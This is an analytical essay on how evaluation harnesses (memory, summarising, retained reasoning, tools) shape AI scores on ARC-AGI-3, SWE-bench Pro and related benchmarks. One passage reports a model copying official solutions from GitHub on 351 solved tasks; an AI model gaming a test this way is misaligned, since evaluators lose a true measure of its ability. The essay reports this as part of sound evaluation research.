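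Fable 5 completed *FireRed*, which shows that a model can now finish a long Pokémon game without anyone translating the screen into text. Walkthroughs alone can't explain the improvement, because earlier models had probably read them too and still made almost no progress from screenshots. But walkthroughs may help more once a model can see where it is, so this result doesn't show how well Fable 5 would explore a place it had never read about.

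Hu plans to test this with a version of *FireRed* that looks the same but has a rearranged map. Running both versions several times, with and without a text map, could show how much of the progress comes from the guides and how much from the text map.

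## ARC-AGI-3 and what the model is allowed to remember

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed them from scratch, so a model could not have read walkthroughs for them as it could for *Pokémon*. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. Six months later, one scored 99.9%. Much of that rise came from better models, but some came from letting a model remember more of its own play.

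### The games and the score

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses a game in which one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to copy a pattern in the top left corner.

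According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. To score each level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model takes and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline, since the level would then be worth at most 4%.

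Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on, so the weights in a six-level game add up to 21. A model that clears two levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/21, or 14.3%. If it took twice the baseline on level 2, it would score (1 + 2 × 0.25)/21, or 7.1%. The final score is the average over all the games.

Ten members of the public tried each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it, so people who got stuck do not count. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people finished every level. momom2, a LessWrong user, objects that this method guarantees a high human score. The objection has some force, since OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester would have scored 48%. However, *ARC-AGI-3 human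 baseline now means median, not outlier* explains that ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, and the switch to the more lenient median can only have raised the models' scores.

### Why ARC Prize excluded purpose-built harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. ARC Prize gave the models no tools and told them only that they were playing a game and should try to win, how to submit an action, and that their reply would carry over to the next turn.

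Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. It let the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves instead of rereading the whole record every turn. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the text format of the grids did not hold the models back, which seems right, because Opus 4.6 solved TR87 in that format. The paper also concludes that success with an engineered harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to new ones. This example is weaker evidence for the second conclusion. TR87 is not among the three games that the paper says the researchers worked with, so the 97.1% seems to come from a game that was new to them. If so, the harness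 helped enormously with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another.

More broadly, ARC Prize wants to know how a system copes with problems nobody has prepared it for, as people do when they walk into the testing centre. Someone who knows the games can write strategies into a harness, and the score then partly measures that person's intelligence. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

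Fitting a harness to a particular game can greatly improve a model's performance, even when a model does the fitting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let a model revise its harness after each attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game. The model did 80% better this way than when it used the same budget to improve its attempts with a fixed harness.

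ARC Prize lists custom harnesses in a separate table, the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The highest self-reported score on the public games is 100%, from a system called Tycho, where a model can have a working simulation of the game built and use it to plan. OpenClaw, a general harness that ARC Prize itself adapted, scored 5.2% despite having memory and code tools. The systems differ in date and cost as well as design, so the comparison can't show which features mattered.

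ARC Prize still needed its own harness to run the official test, and how that harness handled a model's memory strongly affected the scores.

### What the official harness discarded

The models in these tests write private reasoning before each reply. ARC Prize's harness kept the boards and the visible replies but discarded the reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest turns. A board has 4,096 cells, at one character or more each, so the history could hold at most 42 boards, while winning a game can take more than 100 actions.

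A model could therefore keep an idea only by writing it in its reply, and the original prompt only hinted at this. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (June 2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only an action, such as "ACTION1". ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly, but didn't retest the six models it had already scored because that would have cost about $40,000. The launch scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be a little too low as a result.

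The missing reasoning also makes it harder to tell why a model failed. A month earlier, ARC Prize had studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to theories based on *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. ARC Prize concluded that the model struggled to compress what it saw into a single theory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered a different explanation in July, arguing that a model without its earlier reasoning had to work out the game again at every turn. Such a model would also keep reopening questions it had settled, so the replays fit both explanations. ARC Prize had used a special run that prompted GPT-5.5 to describe its thinking at greater length, which may have preserved more of that thinking than usual.

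Better memory wouldn't have prevented every failure. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game despite its mistaken hypothesis that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of this mistake into the second level and never recovered.

OpenAI reran the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and two settings already used in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. One returns the model's private reasoning to it at the next turn. The other, compaction, replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. Together they raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI didn't report how much each setting contributed. It has an interest in a higher score, but neither setting contains anything about the games.

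Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to everyone who uses a company's programming interface (its API). He acknowledged that settings would then differ between companies, but considered this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost.

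The comparison in that headline is not valid. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is for the 25 public games, while the 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is for the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores and does not publish. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on those games was 7.8%. There is no simple way to convert between public and semi-private scores. The original paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

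### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the official one described above, with the clearer prompt. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each company built for its own models.

| | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Discards it after each action | Returns it to the model at the next turn |
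| When the history gets too long | Drops the oldest turns | Replaces old turns with a summary |
| Notes | The prompt invites them | The prompt doesn't mention them |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
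| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 versus $26,000 with the Standard harness. Extra reasoning usually helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter.

The bottom row is the most informative. If Astra wrote no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to return, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61 points. Most of that gain probably came from summarising old turns instead of dropping them. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. ARC Prize runs each test only once, though, so chance may have played a part.

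Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage did too, and that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still about eight times as high.

Other companies have since caught up. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the latest scores are 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models still do badly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. The table gives one score per model and doesn't identify the harness. GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the Standard harness, so the difference between them reflects a change of harness as well as a better model.

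### Splitting the gap into parts

Raimondas Lencevicius, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to find out which difference between the harnesses mattered. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, with two intermediate harnesses between the Standard one and the Provider Adapter:

| | Standard | Summary and notes | Summary only | Provider Adapter |
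|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises old turns | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invites notes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Returns private reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Score on FT09 | 18.1 | 100 | 18.1 | 100 |
| Score on SB26 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Score on R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Score on CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The gap between the first and last averages is 71.8 − 9.2 = 62.6 points. Lencevicius divides the change at each step by that gap:

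- Summarising old turns instead of dropping them: (63.1 − 9.2)/62.6 = 86%
- Removing the invitation to take notes: (36.3 − 63.1)/62.6 = −43%
- Returning the private reasoning: (71.8 − 36.3)/62.6 = 57%

These shares add up to 100%, but they depend on the order of the steps. Returning the reasoning accounts for 57% only because Lencevicius had already removed the invitation to write notes. The harness with summaries and notes scored just 8.7 points below the Provider Adapter, or 14% of the gap. Notes and retained reasoning may serve much the same purpose, since either can carry a conclusion from one turn to the next, but Lencevicius didn't test a harness with both.

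The 57% also depends on a single run. One of Lencevicius's two competing preregistered predictions was that returning the reasoning would account for at least half of the gap. In FT09, the model had cleared five of the six levels with the summary-only harness, scoring 71.4, when the run ended in an error. The model had used its whole allowance for writing a summary on reasoning and returned an empty summary. Lencevicius raised the allowance and ran the game again. This time the model cleared three levels and scored 18.1, the figure in the table.

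If the earlier run counts instead, the average for the summary-only harness is (71.4 + 100 + 14.3 + 13.0)/4 = 49.7. Returning the reasoning then accounts for (71.8 − 49.7)/62.6 = 35% of the gap, and the prediction fails. The earlier run would have counted under the original rules, which Lencevicius changed after seeing its result. There was a good technical reason for the change, and the paper reports both results, but the conclusion is not firm because it depends on which run counts.

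Luck could easily produce differences of this size. Two runs of FT09 with the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. Lencevicius also chose games in which the Provider Adapter was already known to help a lot, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other games. Summaries and notes recovered most of the gap without any private reasoning. That finding is more solid, although the 90% interval for the share recovered runs from 54% to 100%.

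Memory was evidently not the obstacle in R11L. The model cleared two of the six levels in every harness, and its scores differ only because it used more actions in some runs than in others. The highest possible score for clearing two levels is 14.3%, as calculated earlier.

### Facts that cannot be looked up again

A game mixes memory with skill and luck, so Lencevicius also built a simpler test. The model sees a fact, works through some routine steps and then has to use the fact to choose one of ten options. In half of the episodes it can look the fact up again. OpenAI's low-cost model GPT-6 Luna played 200 episodes of each kind:

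| | Lookup available | No lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Harness keeps the full history | 200 correct | 200 correct |
| Harness drops the oldest turns | 200 correct | 15 correct |

Fifteen out of 200 is 7.5%, which is close to guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 200 right with a lookup. It got none right without one because it declined to choose an option when it didn't have the fact.

A model can't use a fact that the harness has deleted, so the important result is the contrast between the columns. An evaluator who tested dropping old turns only on tasks with a lookup would conclude that it doesn't lower success rates, and would be badly wrong about other tasks.

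Inviting Luna to take notes raised its score without a lookup from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact it needed in only 21.5% of the episodes. It answered correctly in all of those and did no better than chance in the rest. When a harness combined summaries with notes, Luna succeeded in 92% of the episodes where it had worked out the fact from clues, but only 43% of those where it had been shown the fact. This comparison, which Lencevicius calls exploratory, suggests that Luna is better at keeping its own conclusions than things it has seen.

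In ARC-AGI-3, some forgotten facts are easier to recover than others. The current board is always visible, and a player who forgets what a key does can press it again. But relearning takes extra actions, which lower the score sharply. Ten wasted actions on a ten-action level reduce that level's value to 25%. It is harder to recover a rule the player worked out several levels ago or a list of theories it has already ruled out.

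Forgetting should therefore do more damage later in a game. Lencevicius checked this in ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games:

| Levels cleared, out of those reached | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 39 of 47 | 47 of 50 |
| Level 4 onwards | 15 of 26 | 63 of 75 |

The difference is larger in the later levels, as expected. But a run can fail only the level where it stops, so Lencevicius warns that these figures add little information beyond how far each run got.

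### Help or the removal of a handicap

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every model the same interface and all the information needed to solve each game, while letting the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. It now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things.

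OpenAI thinks the Standard harness takes away the earlier reasoning that its models always have in normal use. OpenAI trains them to work with that reasoning available, and ChatGPT and Codex preserve it. A low score without it may therefore reflect an unfamiliar condition.

The human testers had no instructions, one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to finish it. They also had no scratch pad or code tools, which supports using a bare harness. But they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. To match the Standard harness, a tester would have had to forget everything after each move except the notes already written and the last 40 or so boards. The models did have the advantage of being able to consult exact copies of those boards, which the testers could not. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and machines the same procedure as closely as possible, and neither harness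 quite does so.

On balance, the Provider Adapter seems to remove a handicap. It returns only what the model has already seen or written, or summaries the model made. Unlike a harness that replays human moves, it adds no information about any game. Somebody who had never seen the games could have built it, and customers can use the same features on their own tasks.

That argument would also allow more than Chollet does. Code for searching past moves contains no knowledge of a particular game either, yet he would exclude the Duke harness because its designers made it for this benchmark. His rule therefore depends partly on why somebody built a feature. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside the companies' own products, and the same ideas would then become acceptable.

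The 62.7% result is still useful because it measures how well Astra plays when it has to pick out what matters and write it down, a skill that Luna mostly lacked in the simpler test. It is also the more relevant figure for anyone whose own software discards a model's reasoning.

### Astra's own notation

Neither harness suggests how to describe a board. Astra devised a shorthand for this, and ARC Prize published some examples. In a game with coloured mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, it wrote this plan:

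```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The 8 and 10 are colours, and the plan lists the changes in order. Another note recorded where to click for each operation:

```
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
```

In a game with a moving character, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gave the character's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced.

Astra thus replaced a grid of 4,096 cells with a few dozen characters. For BACON and the Structure-Mapping Engine, people chose which features to represent before the programs ran. Astra had to discover which features mattered by playing, then choose a representation it could use for planning.

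Astra built on the colour numbers and coordinates in ARC Prize's text version of the board. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so a short set of symbols can describe them well, much as LISP happened to suit the elementary mathematics that AM explored. Astra was not the first model to describe the games in symbols. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had translated them into algebra in July and written equations for reflections. ARC Prize considers Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

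ARC Prize hasn't compared the notation with notes in ordinary sentences, so how much it contributed to the score is unknown. Some evidence suggests that models benefit from choosing how to look at a board. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the Duck, a harness that won a contest for open-source systems. The Duck lets a small model choose, as it plays, whether to view each board as a picture, as text or through a tool for examining parts of it. The Duck's developers, Tufa Labs, found that the model played worse when they added tools they had designed by hand.

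Astra went further when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In one game, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way around, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrol movements. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the board. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of Astra and its tools because the human testers could not run code. But PRO-LONG supplied only the means to write programs, whereas Copycat's designers had to give it every concept it could use.

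## Coding benchmarks run with different harnesses

Most coding models can run in any of several harnesses, so researchers have made many comparisons like ARC Prize's, and the results conflict. Zhang and colleagues, in their argument for disclosing harnesses, report that changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results on a corrected version of the same benchmark. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and harnesses each group chose to compare.

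### One repair, from the instruction to the hidden tests

In a SWE-bench Pro task, the agent receives a copy of a program's code and a written instruction that describes the problem and lists requirements. The agent changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent has never seen.

An instruction can reveal to the agent where the fault is and what kind of repair it needs. One instruction, for the email program Tutanota, was to update the error-handling block around a particular decryption call. Dan and colleagues rewrote it to describe only how the program should behave when decryption fails.

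An instruction can also leave out something essential. A task for the security scanner vuls involved listing the applications on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read the name of an application in a folder called Sample.app, the hidden test required it to report "Sample", but the instruction didn't say to remove ".app". Agents reported "Sample.app" and failed. Once the instruction mentioned the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved the task, which none had done before. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, most often because of unstated requirements or faults in the grading software.

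The harness can change what the model sees after the initial instruction. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) traces one attempt to repair code in Django, a framework for building websites. At turn 5, a command returned 683 lines of text. By turn 32, the model had repeated an earlier command and still hadn't changed any code. The harness detected the loop and told the model to stop repeating itself and change its approach. At turn 60, the conversation was taking up too much of the context window, so the harness began shortening old results, cutting the model's view of those 683 lines from 26,684 characters to 512.

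The table shows who decides what in a run like this:

| Stage | The benchmark or harness decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What it reveals about the fault and the expected behaviour | How to interpret it |
| Search | Which search tools exist and how much output the model sees | What to look for and which files to open |
| Edits | Whether there is an editing tool or only a command line | What to change |
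| Tests | How long a command may run and whether the network is open | Which tests to write and run |
| Retries | Whether to warn about repetition or continue a reply that hit the length limit | What to try next |
| Stopping | The limits on time, steps and text | When to submit, if it gets that far |
| Marking | Which hidden tests must pass | Nothing |

Any of these decisions can change the score. Lewis compared the harness above with a second version that kept every old result in view and stopped when the context window was full. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the same model solved 72 of 169 tasks in the first harness and 43 in the second. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the difference almost disappeared. The first harness also included the loop warnings and some safeguards for commands, so Lewis can't say how much of the gain came from shortening old text.

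Network access also affects scores. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

### Evidence that the harness matters a lot

The two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a leaderboard kept by the software vendor Morph. The lower one is from SEAL, a standard harness for the benchmark, and the higher one is from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. In SEAL, the best and worst of six leading models were 4.9 points apart. Changing the harness moved Opus's score by about twice that much.

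Zhang and colleagues also cite much larger gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project run from Princeton. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of code-repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for such tasks and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

These gaps show how much of a model's capability a poorly suited harness can hide. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) designed the general-purpose harness in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* to work on several benchmarks with the same tools and prompts, and the specialised one beat it in 11 of 12 comparisons on these repairs. The gaps are much weaker evidence of how much the choice of harness matters when both options suit the task. Kapoor and colleagues also excluded a harness for a customer-service benchmark after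 discovering that it contained examples from the test.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiment with three models and three harnesses on 100 repairs, running each combination twice. The minimal harness did not retry or compress old text. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
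| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model ranks first in each harness. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Some of the ranking changes are probably luck, though. In the improved harness, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

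The comparison was also more likely to show a large harness effect because Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be different. They say that 7.8 is not a universal figure.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, reports a similar result with ready-made harnesses. Moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by 5.1 to 6.0 points.

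### Evidence that it matters little

In February 2026 the research group METR tested whether its own harnesses were limiting models' performance. Its main measure is a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

METR's simpler harness, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In its other harness, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals to choose the best one. METR compared these harnesses with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons to see how much luck could affect them.

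- With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples.
- With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

The first result is a tie. The second favors METR's harness, but the difference is not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points but gave it no advantage in METR's tests. The two comparisons used different tasks and measured Claude Code against different harnesses. METR's tests also had no user checking the work, whereas Claude Code and Codex normally have one. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to make further changes if the user wanted them, although no user was present.

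A harness comparison also needs a measure of how much scores change by themselves. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. They then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, these are the median shares of tasks whose outcome differed between two runs:

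| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

When Liu and Han reran the harnesses on tasks that only one had solved, the advantage reversed about as often as it held. A researcher who ran each harness only once might have concluded that one was better at those tasks.

Some pairings of harness and model did show real effects. On a larger set of repairs, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Thirty-four attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode had the best result, leading mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

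Cost can vary far more than accuracy across harnesses. One model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that token use differed fortyfold while success rates differed by at most 8 points.

Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks in their corrected benchmark:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
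|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The analysis attributes 31.7% of the variance to the task, 2.65% to the model and 0.29% to the harness. Another 0.36% comes from the interaction between model and harness, meaning that a harness suits some models better than others. The remaining 65% is variation between individual attempts.

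### What a share of the variance depends on

The choice of model can matter a lot even when it accounts for only 2.65% of the variance. For example, if one model solves 90% of tasks and another solves 96%, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the overall average is 0.93 and the total variance is 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.065. Each model's average is 0.03 away from the overall average, so the difference between models contributes 0.03² = 0.0009. That is only 1.4% of the total variance, although the second model fails less than half as often as the first.

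Small shares of variance are normal when the calculation uses individual successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues compared average scores, which leaves out most of the variation between tasks and attempts. Their figures are therefore on a different scale from Dan and colleagues' percentages, but the ratio of model variance to harness variance is comparable. In the corrected benchmark, the variance between models is about nine times the variance between harnesses, nearly the reverse of the earlier result.

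That ratio depends heavily on including Inkling, a weak model. Without it, the averages in the table above for the other two models give a model variance only about twice the harness variance, and both are tiny.

The effect of the harness also depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that already solves 96% of them can gain at most four percentage points from a better harness. On the 51 hardest tasks in the same runs, Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, a gap of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the whole benchmark.

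Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found an even smaller role for the harness. Their tests, called Corral, cover eight scientific fields in more than 25,000 runs. In one task, the agent must identify the ions in a sample by choosing chemical tests before the sample runs out. They ran three models in each of two harnesses to vary the model and the harness independently.

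The researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate questions, then used these estimates to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their formula explained, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

Here the choice of systems favoured a large model effect:

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
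| Zhang and colleagues | Three of similar strength | Three designed to differ | Harness variance 7.8 times model variance |
| Dan and colleagues | Two strong, one weaker | Three ready-made | Model variance about nine times harness variance |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, of very different strength | Two simple loops | Reasoning ability 41.4% of explained variance, harness 1.5% |

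Corral is good evidence that switching from one simple harness to another does not turn a weak model into a strong one. Ríos-García and colleagues make the stronger claim that work on harnesses alone cannot repair the models' poor scientific reasoning, but testing two simple harnesses can't establish that.

A more extreme form of help was to start the agent with part of a successful earlier attempt. In a machine-learning task, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. In the hardest fields, including ion identification, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. At that point the help is mostly completed work, so the score is weak evidence of what the agent could do with a better harness.

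The researcher also has to decide where to count the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, defines the "harness share" as the harness effect plus the interaction. That would make the harness share in the corrected SWE-bench Pro 0.65%, more than double the 0.29% for the harness alone. But the interaction depends on the model as much as on the harness, so adding it to the model's share would be equally reasonable.

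### Whether better models need less help

If strong models do for themselves what a harness used to do for them, the gaps between harnesses should shrink over time. The 34-point gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and the 1-point gaps for GLM-5.3 seem to support this, but they come from different tasks and harnesses. A fair test has to use the same tasks and the same set of harnesses, and change only the model.

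Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, made several such comparisons. The table shows how many points a more elaborate harness added to the score in mini-SWE-agent:

| Tasks and harness | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 13.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.5 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 9.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.1 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
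| SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode | about 6 (Qwen3-Max) | 2.7 (Qwen3.7-Max) |

The gain shrank every time. A lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain this, because OpenHands removed 29% of the failures for the weaker Claude model but only 16% for the stronger one. The Qwen result is less certain, because 2.7 points is eight of that test's 300 tasks, and rerunning the test unchanged could move the score by as much.

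DeepSeek's models followed a different pattern on SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the newest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may need some skill before it can use a complicated harness, and that a very good model no longer needs one.

The trend reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent can run a finished program but can't see its code, and has to write its own version from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long. The two newest models gained 7 to 9 points from OpenCode, while weaker models showed no consistent gain. Hu and colleagues saw something similar on a set of varied tasks with existing code. They think developers may have trained recent models specifically on repairs like those in SWE-bench, which would make a harness less necessary for that kind of work.

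Part of the help on ProgramBench was also specific to the benchmark. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. The largest gain, 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max, came from sub-agents written for these tasks, such as one that compares the new program's behaviour with the original's. Sub-agents for general software work lowered the score. Writing the specialised sub-agents required knowing the kind of task in advance, though not the answer to any particular task.

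Compressing old text also lowered the same model's score, by 4.9 points, although shortening old results had helped a lot with Lewis's small context window. ProgramBench tasks require details from early in the run, and the model had plenty of room to keep them.

Liu and Han's results are similarly mixed. On their larger set of repairs, changing the harness moved scores by up to 4.7 and 9.2 points for the two Qwen models, but only about 2 for the stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. On the hardest tasks, though, DeepSeek had the 14-point gap.

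Basic tools still make a large difference to strong models. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested agents on machine-learning projects. The biggest improvement came from letting the model read files and run code, instead of having it write a whole program from a description and see only the error messages. When the harnesses had those tools and equal time, four elaborate ones did no better than one long session in a simple harness with any of the leading models tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one elaborate harness was ahead on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

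So the gap between good harnesses has narrowed on familiar repair tasks, but that isn't a general rule about better models.

### Dividing the credit

When help is worth more to one model than to another, there is no obvious way to divide a score between them. These invented scores show the problem:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 50 |
| Strong model | 60 | 65 |

The help raises the weak model's score by 40 points and the strong model's by 5. The strong model scores 50 points higher than the weak one without help, and 15 points higher with it.

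Going from the weak model without the harness's help to the strong model with it raises the score by 55 points. If you add the help first, the harness accounts for 40 of those points and the model for 15. If you change the model first, the model accounts for 50 and the harness for 5. The shares in ARC-AGI-3 also depended on the order in which Lencevicius changed the harness's features.

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average both:

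- Harness: (40 + 5) / 2 = 22.5
- Model: (50 + 15) / 2 = 32.5

These add up to 55. Game theorists call this the Shapley value, and it treats the model and the harness equally.

The same division works for the real OpenHands scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% in OpenHands, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and 70.4%. Changing both the model and the harness raises the score by 17.6 points. The harness accounts for 13.6 of those points (77%) if it changes first and 5.5 (31%) if the model changes first. The average across the two orders is 9.5 points for the harness and 8.1 for the model.

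The average is a convention, and no experiment could show that it is the true split. In the invented example, the help adds 40 points to the weak model's score and 5 to the strong model's, so neither gains the average of 22.5. The 40 is the relevant figure for someone who can afford only the weak model, and the 5 for someone who already has the strong one. The gains of 40 from the help and 50 from the stronger model would add up to 90 if they were independent, but together they come to 55 because the help and the stronger model solve many of the same problems. The missing 35 points are the interaction, and averaging the orders subtracts half of them from each gain, which is fair but doesn't describe anything that happened in the test.

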